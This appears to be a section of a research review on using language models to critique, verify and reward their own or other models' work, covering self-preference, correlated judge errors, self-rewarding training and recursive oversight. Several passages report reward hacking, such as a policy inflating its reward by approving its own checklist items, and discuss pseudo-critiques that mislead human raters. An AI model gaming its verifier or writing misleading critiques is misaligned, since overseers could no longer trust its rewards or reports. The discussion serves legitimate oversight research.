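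verifier gain = checker's precision − writer's accuracy without a checker

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and, when checking its own work, approves 90% of its right answers. If it also approves 30% of its wrong answers, about 82% of the approved answers are right, a gain of about 22 percentage points. If it approves 80% of its wrong answers, the gain is only about 3 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. A checker approved more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Reasoning training made models better at checking other families' answers but reduced what they gained from checking their own.

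Some of this has a harmless explanation. Qwen3 models already checked their work while solving a problem in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for two older families, so there were fewer errors left for a second check to find. The comparison also favours other families because they include weak models, whose answers have more room to improve, while a strong model that checks itself starts with accurate answers.

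Models from different families also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would make even unrelated models agree. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies.

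Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is about 0.5.

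All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, using a critic from a different developer will help less.

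A second critic helps less the more it misses the same flaws as the first. If two critics each miss 30% of flaws independently, 9% of flaws are missed by both. If the second critic misses two thirds of the flaws that the first one misses, 20% are missed by both.

More recent judges share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of judge, called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Shared training could explain this, but so could unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

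### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A judge can also favour an answer because it wrote that answer. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own texts above other texts that people considered equally good. The models could also recognise their own writing more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to be better or worse at this, its preference for its own writing rose or fell too, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference.

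A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguished this justified preference from bias by using questions with known answers. They looked at pairs in which only one answer was right, either the judge's or another model's. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

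The 86% could come from a bias towards its own work, or from the same misunderstanding that produced the wrong solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. They then calculated

bias towards itself = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer)

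with the same better answer as the alternative each time. The results varied widely:

| Judge and task | Preferred its own inferior answer | Bias towards itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general requests | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

On average, this comparison explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

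This is only partly reassuring for self-critique, because a judge that approves a mistake whoever makes it will also approve it in its own answers, and training will still reward those answers. The finding is more useful for choosing a remedy. Disguising who wrote an answer can remove at most the bias in the last column, and correcting the remaining errors requires a judge that understands the question better.

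Chen and colleagues also found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias that remained after their comparison. Reasoning may help a judge find mistakes in general without changing how it treats its own text.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

A lenient judge does more damage when a model repeatedly revises its work to score higher. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays, with one copy acting as author and another as judge, giving scores and written advice. After five rounds of revision, the judge's scores were well above those of human readers, who thought the essays had become worse in the last round. The human scores rose along with the judge's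 on grammar and punctuation, but levelled off or fell on depth, detail and style.

The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it saw each essay separately. The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the marking criteria in the same way. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and human scores for its essays were still rising in the later rounds.

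The model's weights stayed fixed in that experiment, whereas *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts. The researchers first turned each prompt into a checklist. For a request to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist covers the number of points, the subject and the forbidden word. The model writes an answer and then, as verifier, decides whether the answer meets each item. In the simplest version, its reward is the share of items it approves.

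Because the writer and verifier share weights, the policy can raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving more requirements. If an answer meets two of three requirements, a verifier that approves everything raises the reward from 0.67 to 1 without changing the answer. Once every answer earns full marks, the policy can no longer learn which are better. Without safeguards, the policy's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

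### How the researchers stabilised training

Dash and colleagues added several safeguards. The verifier votes several times on each item, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains on examples with known labels, so that its standard doesn't depend only on what the policy tends to write. They add recent answers to this training data when the votes are clear. Out of eight votes, an item is labelled as met if it gets six or more approvals and as not met if it gets three or fewer. Items with four or five are left out.

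The last safeguard is a penalty for approvals in answers that fail at least one item. The full objective is

answer reward + λ_v · verdict accuracy − λ_p · approvals in failed answers

where λ_v and λ_p set the strength of the two corrections. The penalty directly opposes the tendency to approve everything. But an answer that uses the forbidden word may still have the right number of bullet points, and the penalty discourages that correct approval too. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better than a stronger one.

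| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy, with all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Unchanging copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| Separate model, 20 billion parameters | 200 | 82.4% |
| Separate model, 120 billion parameters | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact checks by a program | 200 | 87.2% |

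With the safeguards, the policy improved over a short run, but the researchers don't report whether it would have stayed stable for 400 steps. The unchanging copy couldn't become more lenient during training, but the policy learned nothing useful from it. Separating the verifier from the policy removes one way to inflate the reward, but the verifier still has to be good enough for the policy to learn from.

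### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it can correct | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in a new conversation | Leniency towards an answer in the same conversation | Processing the answer again; the model keeps its misconceptions |
| Separate critic | Rewards that rise because the policy loosens its own verdicts | Running, and often training, a second model |
| Critic from another family | Some mistakes that related models share | Less access to what the writer knows; many mistakes still overlap |
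| Planted errors | Uncertainty about whether a critic is right | Work to plant them; they may differ from natural errors |
| Fresh human labels | Mistakes that models share but people can recognise | Paid time; people also miss flaws |
| Partly verifiable rewards | Inflated scores on requirements a program can check | Writing the checks; other requirements still need a judge |

A separate critic can be fairly small, like the one in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, but it may need retraining as the policy changes, which adds a training run to every round. A fixed critic avoids this extra training, but the policy has more time to learn its weaknesses, as it did with the fixed judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

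A critic from another model family may have no way to know about an assumption that the writer relied on but never wrote down, so choosing one gives up the advantage that Saunders and colleagues wanted from self-critique. Using both kinds of critic would keep that advantage and add a partly independent check, but it would also produce more critiques to read and more false complaints to reject.

Planted errors, human labels and automatic checks can add information that none of the models has. McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs for this reason when they trained CriticGPT. Relying on planted errors alone is risky, however, because Tsui found that models recovered from planted mistakes far more easily than from their own. Developers also need to test a critic on the policy's latest answers, in the format the critic will use during training.

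Those tests require knowing which answers are good, and on open-ended tasks this usually means paying people to grade them. Pan and colleagues paid readers $25 an hour and had three of them grade each essay. If each reader takes ten minutes, that is $12.50 per essay, which is far too much to spend on every answer in a training run but affordable for a regular sample. The readers need to judge at first without seeing the model's critiques, or they may repeat its mistakes.

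Automatic checks are easy to run once written, but they can cover the easy part of a task and miss the rest. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two science fiction books in which the answer must end with "Happy Reading!". A program can count the books and find the closing phrase, but it can't easily check whether the books are science fiction.

A model can judge the remaining requirements if the checklist includes them. In this experiment, poor checklists lowered the policy's score more than poor verdicts did. With the 20-billion-parameter verifier, replacing the model-written checklists with the true requirements raised the score from 82.4% to 85.9%. Also replacing the verifier with exact checks raised it only to 87.2%.

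## Critique as instruction following and the improvement cycle

"Find the flaws in this answer" is an instruction like any other, so a model that has learned to follow instructions should be able to write critiques, and its critiques should improve as it gets better at following instructions. If developers use the critiques to reward the model's answers, better critiques should make the rewards more accurate, and training on more accurate rewards should further improve the model's ability to follow instructions.

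The first part of this argument has some support. Saunders and colleagues asked a model trained in the style of InstructGPT to critique summaries, using either an instruction alone or a few examples in the prompt. They found its critiques "surprisingly helpful" given that it had no training on this task, though less helpful than those of a trained critic.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also treats judging an answer as an instruction to follow. A prompt asks the model to score its own answers, and the model is then trained on those scores. How well the model judged depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A model that had not been trained to judge agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt had it add up points for separate qualities, but on only 26.6% when the prompt had it choose among five descriptions.

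A model told to look for flaws needs knowledge to recognise them, which the instruction can't supply. How much the cycle can improve the model depends on where that knowledge comes from.

### Who judges in each round

In recursive reward modelling, people judge both the answers and the critiques in every round, whereas in a self-rewarding cycle people contribute only at the start and the model trains directly on its own judgments.

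In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leike described a slower form of the human version that runs from one generation of models to the next. In it, people align a system about as capable as themselves, that system works out how to align its successor, and so on. At each step, people need to trust the new system enough to rely on its help with the next one.

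The self-rewarding version is much cheaper because nobody has to pay raters, and it avoids the wait for their ratings. Yuan and colleagues also wanted to remove two limits of ordinary RLHF. Human ratings may cap what a model can learn, and a fixed reward model can't improve while the policy trains.

Human ratings can give a model new information, such as that readers find an explanation confusing, but the model's own verdicts can't. Self-training can still help, because a model may give a wrong answer that it would label as wrong if prompted to check it. This works only while the model judges answers better than it writes them.

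### A toy model of the cycle

A simple calculation shows what decides how far the cycle goes. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the critic starts with a lead of g points over the answerer on some common scale of quality. Each round of training closes a fraction k of that lead, so the answerer gains kg. A share t of this gain passes to the critic, which improves by tkg. The lead that remains is

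new lead = g − kg + tkg = g · (1 − k(1 − t))

Adding up the answerer's gains over all rounds gives

total gain = g / (1 − t), if t is below 1

With a lead of 10 points and k = 0.5, the gains are:

| Share passed to the critic (t) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.81 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.51 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No limit |

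The fraction k affects how quickly the gains arrive but not their total. The share t matters far more, but it is hard to measure in a short experiment. After three rounds, a cycle whose gains will stop at 100 points has gained 14.3, while one whose gains will never stop has gained 15.

If training makes the critic worse, t is negative and the total is smaller than the original lead. The calculation also assumes that t stays the same from round to round, that quality has no upper limit, and that a higher score means a better answer. The last assumption fails when the model learns to inflate its own rewards, as it did in Dash and colleagues' experiment.

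### Two rounds of self-reward

Nobody appears to have published a full run of the human version, so the evidence on repeated rounds comes from models that reward themselves. Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B and two small sets of examples. One had 3,200 instructions with good human answers. The other had 1,630 examples of a model justifying and scoring answers that people had already ranked. The researchers kept only the examples where the model's scores matched the human ranking.

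In each round of self-training, a separate, fixed model generated new prompts. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair, and the model learned to prefer the higher-scoring one through direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

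| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, compared with the start | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

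The improvement in judging is the most direct evidence for the instruction-following argument. Neither round added new examples of judging, and the researchers suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. If they are right, t would be above zero in the toy model.

But the effect was small. The examples based on human rankings had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, a gain of 13.6 points, while two rounds of self-training added only 3.0 points. The second round also slightly reduced how often the answers that the model gave full marks were the ones people had ranked highest.

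The win rate rose by about five points in each round and showed no sign of levelling off. Some of the rise may reflect GPT-4's preference for longer answers, since the model's answers more than doubled in length. The researchers also compared the final model with one trained only on the human-written answers, judging responses to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the final model's response for 66% of the prompts and the other model's for 18%.

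At the same time, the model got fewer mathematics and factual questions right. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that their training prompts had little to do with these tests, so a small decline isn't surprising. They also found that the method did little to improve mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that it mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. They expected the gains to level off eventually. They had not yet tested for reward hacking or run safety evaluations.

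A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), tries to make the model's judging improve faster by having the model also compare its own judgements and train on the ones it prefers. This adds a level to the cycle but no new outside information.

### How quickly the lead runs out

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain from its own verdicts before any training took place. They had it write 128 answers to each question and check each one, then calculated

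generation-verification gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

This is close to the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues later measured. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Training the model to imitate the kept answers should then raise its accuracy to about 75%.

In the first round of training, two of the models improved by more than their gap. They had learned to put their answers in the format that the test required. Researchers who measured only accuracy after training, and not the gap, could have mistaken the improvement for better reasoning.

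Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. In the toy model, if the lead shrinks to a twentieth of its original size in three rounds, t is at most about 0.37, so the total gain is at most 1.6 times the original lead.

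The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models rejected correct answers they rarely produced and settled on wrong ones. Each round may therefore remove some of the good answers that the models could have learned from in later rounds.

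There was almost nothing to gain on trivia questions, where the gap was below one point for every Qwen2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen2 model from about 9% to 26% but didn't help the smaller ones. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than solving the puzzle, at least for large puzzles, but a model can't benefit from this unless it can check the grid.

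Even on mathematics, the smallest models had no useful gap. With suitable ways of checking answers, the gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, after the researchers adjusted for how much room each model had to improve. They tested open models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may start with a larger gap. That may not let them improve for more rounds, because the larger models in the study stopped improving just as quickly as the smaller ones.

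A model can also widen the gap by combining different ways of checking. The largest Qwen2 model had a gap of 2.5 points on the mathematics problems with its best single method, and 3.65 points when an answer had to pass all three methods.

### Facts that a model has half learned

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it themselves. In most cases this gap closed as the models learned the facts fully. This suggests that a self-rewarding cycle could work even on trivia, but only while the gap lasts.

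GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when asked about real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor confirm a fact when little had been written about it, but could do both when a lot had been. In between, they could often confirm facts they couldn't state.

A self-rewarding cycle could therefore recover facts that a model has half learned, but it couldn't teach the model new ones. Song and colleagues may have found almost no gap because few of their questions fell into this middle range. Their test was also harder in one respect, because each model had to reject its own wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, and a model may be more likely to accept its own.

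The models also handled changed facts poorly. After training on a new answer, they stopped giving the old one but still confirmed both as correct. The training data included no statement that the old answer was now false, and news reports rarely include one either. A critic trained this way might approve an answer that names a former prime minister as the current one, and the reward would not correct the mistake.

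### Does better answering make a better critic?

The cycle can continue only if progress in answering carries over to critique. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this on mathematics problems. They trained one copy of a model only to give correct answers and another only to judge whether its own answers were correct. They then tested both copies on answering problems and on judging another model's solutions.

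| Model size (parameters) | Correct verdicts before training | After training on answers | After training on verdicts | Correct answers after training on answers | After training on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training on answers made one model a better judge and another a worse one, and the average change across the three models was almost exactly zero, so t in the toy model would be about 0. Training on verdicts, however, produced answers about as good as training on answers did, so the skill carried over from judging to answering, which is the reverse of what the cycle needs.

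The models trained on verdicts also used fewer tokens (words or parts of words) to reach their answers. The largest used about a quarter as many as the copy trained on answers. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to check its work when something was wrong, instead of repeatedly writing what only looked like checks. To test this, they planted mistakes in partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue. The copy trained on verdicts recovered more often than the one trained on answers, which did little better than the original model.

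*Critique-Coder* had reported a different result for programs, where a model trained only to judge did worse than one trained only to write. In both cases, combining the two kinds of training gave the best result or close to it. When Chen and colleagues alternated between the two, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 40.3% of the problems correctly. When they mixed both tasks into every training step, it answered only 37.2% correctly, less than with training on answers alone.

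This suggests that training the critic directly in every round, instead of hoping that it improves along with the answerer, could keep the cycle going. This requires correct labels. Chen and colleagues took theirs from known answers, and gave the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that it couldn't do well by approving everything. Their models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so the experiment doesn't show that training on written critiques would have the same effect. They trained each model for a fixed 1,000 steps and didn't test whether the benefit would continue over many rounds.

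### Outside evidence for the critic

Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, combines self-reward with automatic checks. The company's own account, *Kimi K2*, describes how the model judges its own answers on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a research report. The model compares pairs of answers using a set of written criteria, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). For mathematics and code, the rewards come instead from known solutions or unit tests, as *Born To Be Agentic* reports.

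Moonshot AI also keeps updating the critic on the model's attempts at these checkable tasks, which gives the critic evidence of correctness from outside the model. The company relies on some of the resulting accuracy carrying over to judging writing, but a critic that spots faulty code could still reward a well-written report that draws the wrong conclusion. K2's benchmark scores reflect all of its training, so we can't tell from them how much the self-critique added or whether its benefit levelled off.

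The approach was unusual at this scale. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that reward hacking had spoiled most earlier attempts to use language models to judge quality. DeepSeekMath-V2, another self-improving system from 2025, started with scores from mathematicians.

Two papers from October 2026 use outside evidence to improve the judging criteria. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, that evidence is the record of which of an agent's attempts at a task succeeded. A model reads reports of the attempts and proposes criteria that would distinguish the successes from the failures, giving priority to failures that no existing criterion caught. It also looks for criteria that applied to nearly every attempt and writes sharper versions of those that reflect a real concern. As the agent's mistakes change, the criteria can change with them.

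*Reward Engine* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It tests an evaluator on counterexamples before using it, and accepts a repair only if the evaluator still handles the earlier cases correctly. It then freezes the evaluator while it is in use, so the evaluator can't become more lenient.

### More capable, but with what aim?

These experiments measure ability, but a model could become better at following instructions and writing critiques while learning to aim for something slightly different from what people want. In the interview with Wiblin, Leike gave the example of developers who want a model to learn not to make mistakes, but whose ratings are equally consistent with it learning to avoid only the mistakes people would find. A more capable model has more ways to make only mistakes that people would miss.

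In the 2023 podcast *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan asked whether the cycle could train models to write "pseudo-critiques", which sound convincing but don't identify real problems. People might accidentally reward such critiques, then use the resulting critic to help them judge the next critic, which would make them even better at picking out critiques that sound convincing. Ratings could then rise each round without the critiques becoming more accurate.

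Leike called this a valid concern and proposed ways to measure it. Researchers could deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether people with assistants catch it. They could also take a good answer, plant a subtle flaw in a copy, and show a person one of the two versions at random. They could then compare the share of flaws people find with different kinds of assistance. An AI system could plant the flaws, which might make them more like the flaws AI systems really introduce. People would then check its explanation of why the altered version is worse.

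Filan objected that the explanation might only seem right. Leike accepted that the method doesn't provide ground truth in the strict sense, but thought it could still make people very confident.

Another test is to have experts mark the decisions of non-experts who worked with an assistant. Leike saw two difficulties with this. First, experts can be wrong, and in alignment research they disagree about a great deal. Second, the non-experts need to know something about the subject. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, people who couldn't program didn't know what to ask the assistant to find problems in code.

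Leike's broader reply, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, is that people should evaluate each kind of assistance separately before using it to evaluate harder tasks, rather than rely on good aims carrying over from one task to another. They can repeat these checks whenever they need to. If a model became a better programmer, people would still have to check that its critiques were sound. Leike wanted the checks to continue after a model's release, so that a highly capable system always has some chance of being supervised. A reward model could rate the tasks that people don't, as long as people rate a random sample of the same kind.

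How well this works depends on how reliably people can recognise misleading critiques. Suppose 5% of a critic's critiques are misleading. A person who checks 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one misleading critique. If they recognise a misleading critique only 45% of the time, they need to check about 130 for the same chance of catching one. If they can't recognise this kind of misleading critique at all, they won't catch one however many they check.

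Rechecking is therefore a good answer to the objection when a person can confirm a critique after reading it, but a weak one for Filan's pseudo-critiques, which people mistake for real ones. Planted flaws help with pseudo-critiques because the researchers know where the flaws are. Rechecking also applies only to the version of the cycle in which people judge. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, people ranked answers before the self-training and compared a few afterwards, but nobody checked the judgements in between.

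Developers also have to keep some checks out of the training. Leike told Wiblin that developers need separate methods for training a system and for confirming that the training worked. If human rechecks become part of the reward, the model can learn to pass them without becoming more trustworthy.

Speed is another difficulty, because a self-rewarding cycle can run as fast as its hardware allows, while people need time to check each kind of assistance. A reader of Leike's essay worried that alignment work would always lag behind the growth in capabilities. Leike told Filan that very rapid AI progress was "reasonably likely", and that automated alignment researchers could keep up by doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. People could recheck only a tiny share of that work. OpenAI had also acknowledged in 2022 that even the least capable models able to help with alignment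 research might be too dangerous to use if they weren't properly aligned.

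## Critiques of critiques

If people can't check a critique unaided, recursive reward modelling adds an assistant to criticise it and, if necessary, another to criticise the second critique. Each level can introduce new mistakes and pass on old ones. The closest early experiment with several levels used summaries instead of critiques.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Collecting judgements of whole books would have been very expensive, because a labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. The researchers instead cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining.

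The training was ordinary RLHF at every level, but labellers above the first level read only the summaries from the level below. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

To test the result, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

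Summaries of whole books scored well below the summaries at any single step, because they contained the mistakes of every step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller who sees only this summary has no reason to doubt it.

Poor summaries also made the next level harder to judge. Labellers agreed with one another less when they were given less coherent summaries. Training on every level worked no better than training on the first passages and one summary that combined them. The last large model trained on every level was worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

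Labellers rated each summary against the text the model had worked from rather than the book. Wu and colleagues thought that letting them consult the book might have limited the build-up of errors, but GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the simpler version was easier to run. The experiment therefore tested several levels of assistance without letting people consult the original, although that is how a person would normally check a critique.

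### How errors build up

The earlier toy calculation was a recurrence, which gets the error rate at level k from the rate one level below. With e as the error that each level adds, it is:

E(k) = e + c · E(k−1), starting from E(0) = 0

More exactly, e is the share of judgements that are wrong even when the help from below is right. If that share rises to w when the help is wrong, then c = w − e. With e at 5%, the error rates are:

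| c | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Eventual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

If c is below 1, the error rate approaches e / (1 − c). If c is 1, errors add up and reach 50% after ten levels. That slightly overstates the worst case for a single chain, because it counts a judgement twice if it would have been wrong for two reasons. Even if wrong help always leads to a wrong judgement (w = 1), c is only 0.95.

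In a tree, c can be greater than 1. A book summary that combines a dozen others can go wrong because of a mistake in any of them, though it may also leave out the mistaken detail. Wu and colleagues didn't measure c, but they noticed that extra training on the passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

### Does each critique make the next one easier?

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and whether the pattern continues at higher orders. They gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. One person answered a question and explained their reasoning. Another read two such answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. A third read both answers and two critiques, criticised the critiques and gave their own answer. For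 two of the sets, the researchers added a third order of critique.

| | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: accuracy | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| English: minutes | 18.4 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| English: confidence out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Mathematics: minutes | 14.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 14.1 |
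| Mathematics: confidence out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

People became more accurate and more confident with each higher order of critique, and took no longer overall despite having more to read. But a critique of critiques also takes more work, since it requires two answers, two critiques and a final judgement. The researchers therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort, either among five separate answers or among three critiques of the same two answers.

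| Test | Vote among five answers | Vote among three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

In English and the civil service exam, criticising the critiques beat a vote among three critiques by less than one question, which is worth about 1.6 points. The two methods tied in Chinese, and the clearest gain was four points in mathematics. Most of the improvement over separate answers came from having critiques at all. The third order did somewhat better, beating a vote among three critiques of critiques by 4.2 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics.

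Another control took the most common answer among those a person could already see. People were more accurate than this majority vote in every test, so they were not merely following the majority. In mathematics, people critiquing critiques were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the vote.

The experiment measured whether people answered the original question correctly, not whether they judged the critiques correctly. Participants could see the question, so they could have used the critiques as hints. The results show that critiques help people answer, but they are weaker evidence that critiques are easier to judge.

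### People checking models that outperform them

In a second experiment, the same people judged work by two Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, which the models answered better than the people did. The models wrote the answers and the lower-order critiques, and a person gave the final judgement. The table shows the people's accuracy, with the accuracy of the work they judged in brackets.

| Test and model | Person alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third-order critique |
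|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

People usually improved on the model's work, even though they were worse than the model at answering the questions directly. In three of the four cases, they were less accurate at the third order than at the second, although the differences were only a few questions.

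The researchers had also removed every question that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. The questions a model always answers wrongly matter most for oversight, because its critiques are likely to repeat the mistakes in its answers.

### When both inputs are wrong

Models did much worse than people when they handled every order themselves. In most cases, their critiques and higher-order critiques were no more accurate than their first answers. Wen and colleagues then looked at how a critic's accuracy depended on the two pieces of work it received. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the results were:

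| Task | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Critique of critiques | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Third-order critique | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

When the inputs disagreed, the model was right little more than half the time, and when both were wrong, it was almost always wrong too. At the second order, it was wrong 2.9% of the time after two right inputs and 98.4% of the time after two wrong ones, which gives a rough estimate for c of about 0.96. This estimate is probably too high, because both inputs are more often wrong on hard questions, which the model might have got wrong anyway.

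A similar calculation for people gives a much lower figure. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters who saw an assistant's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, were wrong on 20.7% of sentences where the verdict was right and 36.0% where it was wrong, a difference of about 15 points. Raters without help showed a difference of about 10 points on the same sentences, which suggests that the sentences the assistant got wrong were harder. The remaining 5 or 6 points suggest that c was around 0.06, but this estimate is very uncertain. The value of c would have been higher for raters who saw the assistant's full reasoning and verdict, which could mislead them.

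### A second verifier for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a narrower kind of second-level critique, which checks whether the flaws named in a first critique are real. The first-level model, the verifier, reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded it for matching a mathematician's score:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

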